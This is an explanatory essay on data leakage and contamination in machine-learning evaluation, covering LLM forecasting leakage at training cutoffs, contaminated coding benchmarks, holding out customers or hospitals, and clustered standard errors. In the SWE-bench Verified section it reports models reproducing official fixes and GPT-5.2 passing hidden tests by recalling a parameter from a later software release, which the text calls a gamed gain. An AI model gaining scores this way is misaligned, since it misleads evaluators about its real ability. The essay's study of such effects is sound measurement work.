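Adding more questions doesn't help to separate leakage from a real difference in forecasting skill between the two periods. Suppose a model's squared error is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on those from after. Perhaps its error without leakage would be 0.20 in both periods, and leakage lowered the earlier figure by 0.05. Or perhaps nothing leaked and the model forecasts the earlier period better. Both explanations fit the scores equally well. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without outside information, leakage in this example could have lowered the earlier error by anything from 0 to 0.85. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have made up the difference.

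### What half a leak is worth

A model seldom remembers an outcome perfectly. More often it has read something that makes the outcome seem likelier. Zhang and Stadie describe this as a pull on the forecast. If H is the honest forecast, Y the outcome (1 or 0) and w the share of the distance that the leak moves the forecast towards the outcome, the model answers

P = (1 − w)·H + w·Y

The remaining distance to the outcome is (1 − w) times what it was, so the squared error is (1 − w)² times what it was. The leak therefore removes

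(H − Y)² · w(2 − w)

from the error. Take an honest forecast of 0.4 for an event that happened. The squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. A leak that pulls the forecast halfway to the truth turns it into 0.7, and the error becomes 0.3², or 0.09. That saves 0.27 of a possible 0.36, so half the leak gives 75% of the full benefit. A pull of 30% already gives 51%.

The reduction in error also depends heavily on how surprising the outcome was. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, the same halfway pull would have lowered the error from 0.01 to 0.0025, a reduction 36 times smaller. We can therefore infer little about the score from knowing that 5% of a test is contaminated, because the effect depends on which 5% it is. The formula also assumes that leaked information always pulls the forecast towards the truth, but false rumours in the training data can pull it away.

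When two versions built on the same language model are compared, the effect of legitimate recent knowledge mostly cancels out because both have it. The effect of leakage may not cancel, since a new prompt that tells the model to recall related events could raise the pull from 30% to 50%. In the first example, that would halve the error from 0.18 to 0.09 without improving the forecasts. If the new version runs on a newer model, its later cutoff also moves some test questions from the clean side to the exposed side.

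### Two ways to measure leakage

Leakage has to be measured against a reference from outside the test, and Zhang and Stadie offer two. The first is the training cutoff. A model's real ability should change gradually from week to week, while its memory of outcomes should stop where the training data end. If the error jumps upwards at the cutoff, the size of the jump estimates how much leakage lowered the error just before that date. This method, called regression discontinuity, measures leakage only near the cutoff and requires the correct cutoff date. It can also miss leakage if little had been written online about the last events before the cutoff.

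A second way to estimate leakage is a difference-in-differences comparison with a control model whose training data can't include any of the outcomes. For example, the tested model might have an error of 0.14 before its cutoff and 0.20 after, while the control has 0.17 and 0.21 on the same questions. The control's error rose by 0.04 without any leakage. The tested model's rose by 0.06, so the estimated leakage is 0.02 and its corrected error before the cutoff is 0.16. The control can be weaker overall, but without leakage, both models' performance must change over time in the same way, which nobody can fully verify. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the method overestimates leakage. In one comparison, the estimate was not significantly above zero with GPT-5 as the control, but was 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

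Zhang and Stadie tested the methods on leaks they had created. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. They randomly varied how many documents stated each question's outcome, from none to 64. With none, the two copies did equally well. One document improved the squared error by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. At 64 documents, the benefit was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest fifth, although the formula overestimated it there.

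The jump appeared at the right date in the copy trained on the outcomes and not in the other. But its size, 0.052, was about twice the true average benefit of 0.024. Because 83% of the outcomes in the documents were "no", the model had become biased toward answering "no", which made its forecasts worse after the cutoff and exaggerated the jump. A jump is therefore more reliable as evidence that outcomes leaked than as a measure of how much the leak improved the forecasts.

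The methods mostly found no significant leakage in commercial models. None of four leading models showed a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with unrelated clean models. Five models scored better before the cutoff, but showed no significant sign of leakage after Zhang and Stadie subtracted a matched control. These results don't rule out leakage, because the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least roughly 0.05 to 0.11, and planting sixteen documents per question had produced a smaller effect.

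Zhang and Stadie found one positive case. GPT-5.5's error, measured against forecasts that related OpenAI models had made in real time, jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. Jumps at dates that weren't cutoffs reached at most 0.048. But one side of the comparison had only 60 questions, and against unrelated models the jump was 0.034 and not significant. They call the result a signature of leakage, which seems fair, but it would be premature to use 0.078 as a correction.

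### Contaminated tests and harder problems

On mathematics and programming benchmarks too, a model may score worse on new problems either because it had memorised the old ones or because the new ones are harder.

GSM1k is a set of about a thousand problems that researchers had people write in 2024 to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. The comparison is only as reliable as the match between the two sets, as the rebuilt ImageNet tests showed. GSM1k also reveals little about leading models in 2026, because they get nearly all problems of this kind right.

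*LiveCodeBench* (2024) sorts programming contest problems by publication date, so testers can score each model on problems published after its training cutoff. Accuracy fell sharply for a DeepSeek model on problems published after August 2023, and for GPT-4o on those from November 2023 onwards. The drops were mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on problems from AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly steady. A general rise in difficulty would probably have lowered scores on both sites, but LeetCode's problems alone might have become harder.

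A drop in scores is stronger evidence of memorisation if it occurs at each model's own training cutoff, because a change in difficulty would affect every model on the same date. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench with later models whose training data could have covered the whole period. GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither dropped significantly at the other's cutoff. Older models can also help measure difficulty. Li and colleagues gave their financial questions to four models trained before the answers were available, and these scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

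A steady score across a model's training cutoff is limited evidence against contamination, because whether a drop appears depends on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. On the rewritten versions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after their cutoffs. The type of question also affected results on science papers. Most models did worse on papers from after the cutoff when they had to fill in phrases blanked out of the abstracts. On new multi-step problems based on the papers' theorems, eight models did about two points better on the later papers, perhaps because those contained easier results.

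To see why, they took 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of the open model OLMo 2 and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked as most influential for 78% of the blanked-out phrases but only 18% of the rewritten problems. Rewriting evidently makes recall harder, so it may remove some of the false gain along with the evidence for it. But it can't be relied on to remove all of the false gain, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded test questions also raised scores.

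### Coding benchmarks in 2026

LiveCodeBench still dates its problems, but the dates no longer help in testing new models. According to systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release as of July 2026 contained 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. The current models in the cutoff table all have later cutoffs, so they may have seen every problem. There is also little room for improvement. Vals AI has archived its *LiveCodeBench* page, which ranks models on the test, because scores have levelled off. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 90.5%, less than a point ahead of the next model.

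SWE-rebench applies the dated approach to software repair by continually adding tasks like those in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from bug reports and their fixes in public code projects. A tester can use the tasks dated after a model's training cutoff, but only as long as the collection keeps gaining tasks newer than the latest models' cutoffs, and the newest batch is always the smallest part of the collection.

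SWE-bench Verified is a fixed set of 500 tasks that human reviewers selected from SWE-bench in 2024. The tasks come from 12 public Python projects, and for a time the set was the standard test of coding agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for abandoning it.

The first was faulty grading. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that was missing from the task description, and others checked for features it didn't ask for. Even if every task outside the audit is sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, are faulty. A model that solved every fair task and no faulty one would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

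The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the official fix or the exact task text for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. Memorizing the official fix helps most where the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't. The parameter came from a later release of the software. Release notes for software still being written can't be in a model's training data, so this is a gamed gain.

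OpenAI's evidence shows that contamination exists, but OpenAI didn't report how many tasks the models had memorised or how many points this added. The conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvement is reasonable for the top models, whose scores differ by a few points near the ceiling. It is less reasonable for a weak model that rises from 30% to 60%. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" and describes how it runs 484 of the tasks. It cuts off network access and deletes the later history of the code so that an agent can't look up the fix, though the agent could still remember it from training.

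OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro and recommended it as the replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. The best success rate on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If both figures are right, at least about a tenth of all the tasks are broken but counted as solved. Some broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes, which inflates the score whatever the date of the task. OpenAI now favours tests that experienced developers write for the purpose. Keeping the tasks private has the further advantage that no model can have been trained on copies from the web.

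## Holding out whole sources and customers

When the ticket company signs a thirteenth customer, the new tickets will contain templates, product nicknames and email footers that are not in its training data. To test how the model will handle them, the company has to keep some current customers out of training entirely. It first has to work out what counts as a separate customer.

### Choosing the unit

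Tickets belong to threads, threads to users, and users to customers, and some customers share a parent company. Tickets in the same group share hidden causes that affect both the text of a ticket and the correct answer but are not inputs. For example, a customer that has bought only the billing module will write almost only about billing. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that repeating a split at the wrong level can make a score look stable without making it right.

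The ticket company could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the level that will be new in use. Here it is the customer.
2. Look for links between customers. Two subsidiaries may share a help desk, or one consultant may have given several customers the same ticket template. (Code projects have the same problem when they copy files from each other.) Treat closely linked customers as one unit.
3. Keep all of a unit's data on one side of the split. This includes tickets that developers paste into a prompt as examples or read while deciding what to change.
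4. Rotate the units. The company can divide its customers into four groups of three and train four times, holding out a different group each time, so that every customer is "new" once. Any tuning has to use the other nine.
5. Report the gain for each customer as well as the average.

*Advancing the beneficial use of machine learning in health care and medicine* describes the same rotation for hospitals, departments and regions. If the results are good, the final model can train on all the data.

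Average accuracy across held-out sources can hide one where the model hardly works. *Individualized prediction of three- and six-year outcomes of psychosis* held out each of four sites in turn. Accuracy was only 2.3% lower on average than for models trained on the full dataset, but it ranged from 53.0% at one site, where guessing would give 50%, to 69.7% at another.

### Customers and dates together

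A customer who joins next spring will be new to the model and will also write about new faults. To test for both, the company can train a model on nine customers' tickets from months 1 to 10, leaving out 900 tickets at random, and then test it on four sets of tickets.

| | Months 1 to 10 | Months 11 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine known customers | 900 tickets: more of the same work | 1,800 tickets: next month's work for current customers |
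| Three new customers | 3,000 tickets: the backlog of a customer who has just joined | 600 tickets: a customer who joins after the release |

Because the same model is scored on all four tests, differences in the amount of training data can't explain differences between the cells. The pattern of gains across the tests also suggests what a gain depends on. In each of these hypothetical cases, the new version gains five points on the random test.

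| Source of the gain | Known, past | Known, later | New, past | New, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' email footers | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| An old outage message that all customers pasted | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Better understanding of tickets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The "resolved by" field | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last two rows are identical, so the grid can't separate a real improvement from a leak that affects every customer and month.

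The new-and-later cell has to be tested separately because its result can't be predicted from the other three. Suppose the model can recognise a fault either by one customer's nickname for a module or by the name of a bug that was common in spring. Later tickets from known customers still contain the nickname, and old tickets from new customers still contain the bug's name, so the gain holds in both cells. It disappears only in later tickets from new customers, which contain neither clue. This cell is also the smallest, although rotating the held-out customers raises it from 600 tickets to 2,400.

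For maps of where species live, Koldasbayeva (2025) similarly recommends tuning the model on separate blocks of land and then testing it on outside data from a later period.

### When the score falls as the unit grows

A team that isn't sure which records share hidden causes can split its data at several levels and see where the score drops. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, did this with 120 TypeScript software projects. The models used what was known when a line of code was added to predict how soon somebody would remove it, either with its whole file or in a large edit.

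The measure was concordance, the share of pairs of lines in which the line that the model rated as riskier was removed sooner. A random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Gurov kept the model and the lines the same and changed only which lines had to stay on the same side of the split.

| Split | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By commit (a batch of changes saved together) or by directory | About 0.75 |
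| Forward in time | 0.72 |

Lines from one commit tend to last or disappear together. Of those that later disappear, two thirds are removed in a single later commit. A commit often touches several files, so a split by file puts some of its lines in training and others in the test. The model can then learn from the training lines how long the test lines will last, even though none of the inputs came from the future.

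What the lines shared when they were added seems to matter more than their joint removal, which Gurov first blamed. Keeping all lines that were removed together on one side of the split lowered concordance only to 0.77. Splitting by commit lowered it further without separating joint removals.

The drop from 0.83 to 0.75 reveals a leak because a newly written line always belongs to a new commit. Splitting by commit removes only information that the model would never have in use, so the extra 0.08 would not have carried over. At the ticket company, a steep fall between splitting by ticket and splitting by thread would also indicate a leak if the model routes only the first message of each thread. A fall between splitting by user and splitting by customer may not indicate a leak, because current customers' templates will still be there next month. Gurov makes this point about splitting by whole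 project, which gave the lowest concordance but measures something different, how well a model does on projects it has never seen.

Even 0.72 overstates performance, because it was the highest score across five start dates, and the lowest was 0.55. Part of the score also came from identifying which projects were removing a lot of code. When Gurov compared only lines from the same project, forward concordance averaged about 0.55, barely better than chance. Small local edits were more predictable, at 0.71 within projects, and their score fell much less from the file split to the forward test.

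### Links that nobody recorded

Commits have identifiers, but many datasets don't record which items belong together. In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) had this problem with 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids) whose potency against the bacterium *E. coli* had been measured. Like the molecules in drug projects, peptides come in families of close variants, so a model can do well just by recognising the family.

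Their software, also called Refnd, links peptides whose sequences are at least about 50% identical and groups densely linked peptides. It assigns each group to either training or testing, then deletes any training peptide still linked to a test peptide. Using training sets of the same size, they compared this with a random split and with MMseqs2, a standard tool for grouping similar sequences. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured potency, averaged over ten splits.

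| Split | Linear model | Neural network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 | 0.065 |
| MMseqs2 groups | 0.553 | 0.575 | 0.022 |
| Refnd groups | 0.516 | 0.505 | −0.011 |

Replacing the linear model with the network because of the random test would have gained nothing on new families. MMseqs2 was set to the same 50% limit, but many of its test peptides still had closer relatives in the training set. Any grouped split is therefore worth checking afterwards by finding the most similar training item for each test item.

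Lavertu and colleagues think Refnd gives the most realistic score, but they had no newly discovered peptides to test this on. In one random split, the network still led by 0.050 on the 231 test peptides that had no close relative in training. The network may therefore have a real advantage that the Refnd result does not show, although the sample is small.

Links can also form chains. If customer 1 shares a template with customer 2, who shares another with customer 3, and so on, all 12 could end up in one unit, leaving nothing to hold out. The ticket company could then, as Refnd does, cut the chain at its weakest links and delete the training tickets that closely match test tickets.

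### When the model recognises the hospital

Medical imaging shows how much a model can gain from recognising the source. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both, and used the Indiana data only for testing. The table gives each model's AUC for detecting pneumonia.

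| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When the test mixed NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, the model trained on both scored 0.931, far above its score on either hospital alone, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the images, scores 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time on X-rays from each.

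On the same test images, adding the other hospital's data raised the score by only 0.003 at Mount Sinai and lowered it by 0.017 at NIH. At Indiana, the model trained on both scored 0.059 and 0.090 higher than the two single-hospital models, so pooling may have brought a real benefit there. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the margin of error around the score of 0.815 is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.

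Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation. They took 10,000 patients from each of the two training hospitals and varied only how common pneumonia was at each, keeping the overall rate the same. With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model's score rose on the training hospitals' patients, but this gamed gain did not carry over to Indiana.

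The ticket company can check whether its model relies on customer identity by comparing it with a rule that ignores the text and sends each ticket to the team that customer needs most often. If the rule scores nearly as well, most of the model's score may come from knowing who wrote the ticket.

Later work has found similar losses. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that models for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays performed well on sources they had trained on but poorly on others, and attributed this to the models' reliance on cues such as differences between X-ray machines. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of intensive-care models, reports that AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on outside patients, though only a third of the studies had tested their models on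 such patients.

### Failure on a new source can have other causes

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic drugs in several clinical trials. The models were accurate within the trial they were developed on but no better than chance on other trials. Training on all but one of the trials did not improve predictions for the one left out. The researchers suspected the trials were too different from each other.

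Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*: the models may have fitted noise, because they had up to 217 inputs and at most 1,414 patients to learn from. To test this, they mixed patients from 18 trials at random, which rules out differences between trials as a cause, and used 33 inputs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for patients who recovered and patients who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. One type of model scored 0.61 and another 0.58. When they added enough columns of random numbers to match the earlier study's number of inputs, the scores fell to 0.53 and 0.54, close to guessing, even though the models weren't tested on a new source.

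With 33 inputs and more patients, holding out whole trials barely lowered the score. For 16 of the 18 trials, the score was within the range that Hieronymus and colleagues expected for random test sets of the same size. They had tuned the models' settings on all 18 trials, so the held-out trial wasn't entirely new. But balanced accuracy also reached 0.68 on three further trials not used for training or tuning. They call this accuracy far from clinically useful, and they accept that differences between trials may still have contributed to the earlier failure.

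A poor result on new sources therefore needs a comparison with a random holdout that has the same number of training and test cases. It also matters how the good result on the original source was obtained. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018), an earlier version of the study with 1,511 patients from five trials, started with models that had no validation. A drop from an unvalidated model's score combines ordinary overfitting with the effect of a new trial.

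### The dispute over splitting by person

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argued that a test of a diagnostic model must keep all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set. For example, two healthy people might walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a weak predictor of who is ill. But if each person contributes ten recordings and the split is random, a model can learn that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 is healthy, and it will get every test recording right.

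They also used real phone-sensor data from 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. When they split the recordings at random, the error was about 2% even with two people. When they split by person, it was 27% with two people and about 7% with 30. Of 62 published studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions, 28 had split by recording, and their median error was less than half that of the others. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review from September 2026, found two studies that still pooled everyone's daily records before splitting them at random.

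One of the paper's reviewers, Max Little, objected in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) that people's data often differ so much that leaving one person out removes part of the pattern the model needs, which may make the measured error too high. Splitting by person also does not expose other false cues. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can pass the test by detecting age. Little suggests trying both splits, treating a large difference as a sign that the model is recognising individuals, and then fixing the data.

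Saeb's team replied that a diagnostic model will always face people it has no records of, so this difficulty is part of the task. They wrote that with a random split, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length. The other reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, mostly agreed that the split should depend on the intended use. If a model is meant to follow known patients, the test should hold out their later records instead. Varoquaux also advised against testing on one person at a time, because such small test sets give unreliable results.

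Saeb's side has the better argument about diagnosis. A real new patient is as unfamiliar to the model as a held-out one, and in the team's simulation, splitting by person came much closer to the true error on newly generated people. But Little is right that splitting by person can overestimate the error when a study has few participants and the final model will train on many more. The fall from 27% to 7% shows how large the overestimate can be. Little's example of age also holds, because the false cue is in the test data too.

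*Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs, calls it best practice to run both splits and treat one estimate as too high and the other as too low. This gives a useful range, but the true performance may fall outside it. If the next group of patients is tested on different equipment, performance could be worse than either estimate.

### The dispute over splitting by place

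Ecologists have a similar dispute about how to test models that make maps from scattered measurements. In one study of forest biomass in central Africa, R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on how the researchers tested the model. Many ecologists therefore hold out whole blocks of land, so that test points aren't next to training points.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argued in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that nobody should use spatial splits to measure a map's accuracy. They took an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, trained models on samples of 500 points, and calculated each model's real error over the whole area. Random splits estimated this error almost correctly when the sample points were spread over the area, but underestimated it when they were clustered. Spatial splits overestimated it in every case. Wadoux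 and colleagues recommend measuring a fresh random sample of places across the map, which gives an unbiased estimate however similar neighbouring places are.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the experiment and added two cases. In one, the model had to predict a region with no training points, and even spatial splits overestimated its accuracy. They conclude that neither random nor spatial splits are right in general. They propose measuring how far each place on the map is from the nearest training point, then choosing test sets with similar distances from the training data. In the simulation, this gave reliable estimates in every case except the new region. They advise against relying on either the predictions or the accuracy estimate for places unlike anything in the training data.

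Lavertu and colleagues give the same advice for peptides, and it applies to customers too. If 11 of the ticket company's customers are shops and one is a bank, a score on the held-out bank is weak evidence of how the model will do on the next shop. The company could measure how similar recent new customers' first tickets were to the tickets it already had, and hold out customers whose tickets are about as similar to the rest. To come closest to the random sample that Wadoux and colleagues recommend, it would label some tickets from a random selection of the customers who sign up.

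### When future users are existing ones

The strongest reason not to hold out customers is that most future tickets may come from current ones. The test may then reject a useful improvement that consists of learning each customer's habits. Suppose current customers will write 95% of next year's tickets, and a new version gains four points on their later tickets but loses two on those of new customers. The expected gain is

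0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 2 = 3.7 points

The company should probably release this version, perhaps keeping the old one for customers who have just joined. If the company retrains every month, the held-out result describes only a customer's first few weeks.

Harrell (2017), in *Split-Sample Model Validation*, objects to splitting by place or time. Harrell argues that when a model developed in one country fails in another, the researchers have merely discovered that countries differ. Harrell would include the differences between places and periods in a single model and check it by resampling all the data. This makes good use of scarce data when the model will serve the same places again. But Harrell claims only that such a model will be useful for places and times that are at least somewhat represented in the data, which doesn't cover a thirteenth customer.

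In recent medical guidance, the recommended tests also depend on who will use the model. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests that a hospital building a model for itself should test it on its own past patients and then on later ones. Before using the model in care, the hospital can run a silent trial, in which predictions for current patients don't affect their treatment. Tests at other hospitals become important when the model will be used elsewhere. *From bedside to bench* adds that no clinical tool is ever "fully validated", and that outside tests must be repeated as patients and practices change.

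Holding out hospitals helps a developer decide whether a model is ready to offer to others, while a hospital can use a local test to decide whether to switch it on. The psychosis study shows why both are useful, since the average would have been little help to a site where the model barely beat guessing. The ticket company could also run a local test by having its model silently process a new customer's tickets for a month while staff route them by hand.

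### What is missing for commercial services

No published study appears to compare random, time-based and customer-held-out tests on tenants, the customer organisations that share one commercial software service. Studies of users, hospitals and code projects can provide indirect evidence on parts of the problem.

| Evidence | What it can stand in for | Main difference from tenants |
|---|---|---|
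| Users, as in the phone-sensor and grid-computing studies | A model that recognises who produced a record | One person has no company-wide templates or rules |
| Hospitals and clinical trials | Organisations with their own mix of cases and ways of recording them | Equipment and record systems often differ, while tenants share one system |
| Code projects | Groups with their own habits, whose records arrive in related batches | Public projects can copy from each other, while tenants usually can't see each other's data |

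These studies make it likely that some gains at a commercial service will depend on recognising the customer, but they can't show what share. Gains might carry over better between tenants than between hospitals, because all tenants use the same product and report the same faults. Those shared faults also make tenants less independent of each other, so a test on held-out customers from the same months may be too easy.

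A company can collect the missing evidence itself. Whenever a customer joins, the company can run the old and new versions on that customer's first month of tickets and compare the gain with the gain it measured on its held-out customers.

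## Telling a false gain from noise

Suppose a new version of an agent gains 8 points on a random holdout but only 3 points on customers it has never seen. The 5-point difference may come from something that helps only with known customers, or from chance. To judge which, a team needs to know how much each gain would vary with a different sample of tasks and customers.

### The gap and the surviving share

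The gap is the gain on the random holdout minus the gain on later or unseen-source data, here 5 points. If the two tests share no tasks or sources, its standard error comes from the standard errors of the two gains:

SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The surviving share, here 3/8 or about 0.38, is easier to compare between projects but much less stable. If a version gains 1 point on 1,000 randomly held-out tasks, a net gain of ten tasks, and 3 points on unseen customers, its surviving share is 3. The share would be 6 if the net gain on the random holdout were five tasks, and −6 if there were a net loss of five.

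Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that the usual error bars, which assume a bell curve, don't extend to ratios. Fieller's method, a standard alternative, works for ratios, but it gives a finite range only when the gain on the random holdout is clearly different from zero. A team should therefore always report the gap, and add the surviving share only when the gain on the random holdout is several times its standard error.

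### Scoring both versions on the same tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends running both versions on the same tasks and analysing the difference task by task. A task counts as 1 if only the new version solves it, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the gain, and its standard error on n independent tasks is

SE = √(v/n)

where v is the variance of the per-task numbers. For small gains, v is close to the share of tasks on which the versions disagree. If the new version solves 17% of tasks that the old one fails, and fails 9% that the old one solves, the gain is 8 points and v is about 0.25. On 1,000 tasks the standard error is then 1.6 points. If each version had run on its own 1,000 tasks and solved about half of them, it would be 2.2.

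*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that v is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. This is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.16 at 80%, so a reader can roughly check a published comparison using only the accuracy and the number of tasks. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that calculates intervals and significance tests from a table of results per item.

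Part of v is noise between runs, because a language model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Averaging several runs per task reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing the results, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

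Part of the noise in a score comes from the choice of tasks, and repeated runs on the same tasks can't measure it. A model that always gives the same answers gets the same score on every run, but it would score differently on a different set of tasks. The spread between runs is therefore not an error bar for the model's performance on new tasks.

### Counting customers instead of tasks

Tasks from one customer tend to go well or badly together, so 50 tasks from the same customer contain less information than 50 from different customers. Whether this matters depends on what the team wants to claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

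In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) apply similar reasoning to groups. They say an adjustment is justified when the population of interest contains groups that are missing from the sample. The ticket company's random holdout includes all 12 current customers, so a claim about them needs no adjustment for clustering by customer, but a claim about customers who will sign up next year does.

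The size of the adjustment follows from how variances add. Let ρ be the correlation between the gains on two tasks from the same customer. The sum of m such gains has m variances of size v and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the customer's average gain:

(v/m) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The bracket on the right is the variance multiplier, called the design effect. With 1,000 tasks from 20 unseen customers, 50 each, and a correlation of 0.10, it is 1 + 49 × 0.10 = 5.9. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of that, rising from 1.6 points to 3.8. For judging this gain, the 1,000 tasks give about as much precision as 170 independent ones.

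The table compares this test with alternatives. Each row assumes a gain of 8 points on a random holdout of 1,000 independent tasks and 3 points on that row's test.

| Test on unseen customers | Variance multiplier | Standard error of the gain | Size of the 5-point gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, wrongly treated as independent | 1 | 1.6 points | 2.2 |
| 20 customers, 50 tasks each | 5.9 | 3.8 points | 1.2 |
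| 20 customers, 500 tasks each | 50.9 | 3.6 points | 1.3 |
| 200 customers, 5 tasks each | 1.4 | 1.9 points | 2.0 |

A team that ignored customers when calculating the standard error would announce a false gain by the usual standard of about two standard errors. When the error accounts for customers, the gap is only 1.2 standard errors, which luck could easily produce. The share of the gain that survives is just as uncertain, with a 95% range from about −0.6 to 1.5 by Fieller's method.

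Ten times as many tasks from the same 20 customers would barely reduce the standard error. Even an unlimited number would leave it at 3.5 points, because the result would still depend on which 20 customers were sampled. Running each task many times has the same limit. Spreading the original 1,000 tasks over 200 customers would halve the standard error without adding any tasks.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with arithmetic problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, so two equally good models could easily differ by 10 points if each were tested on its own draw of templates. The simple multiplier predicted a 2.8-fold increase, but the actual increase was 3.5-fold. The 100-template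 tests used a large share of the available templates, which made their scores vary less than they would with independent draws.

The correlation varies widely by type of source. In Qiu's data it was about 0.74 for templates but typically only 0.03 for the code repositories in SWE-bench Verified. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found values between 0.08 and 0.16 within repositories for three measures of how coding agents behave, so 0.10 is a plausible figure for an example. But these are correlations of single results, and the formula needs the correlation of gains. Pairing may lower the correlation, since a customer's hard tickets are hard for both versions. The correlation of gains will be high if the change helps some customers and harms others.

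A team can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ. If every customer has the same number of tasks, it can calculate each customer's average gain, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of customers. Miller gives a formula for unequal groups. In Miller's data, adjusting for groups raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

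Some recent studies of agents treat groups of related results as the independent units. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses its 47 templates as the units, not the 201 tasks made from them. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), each model attempted 15 tasks five times. The study resampled whole tasks because intervals based on single attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower.

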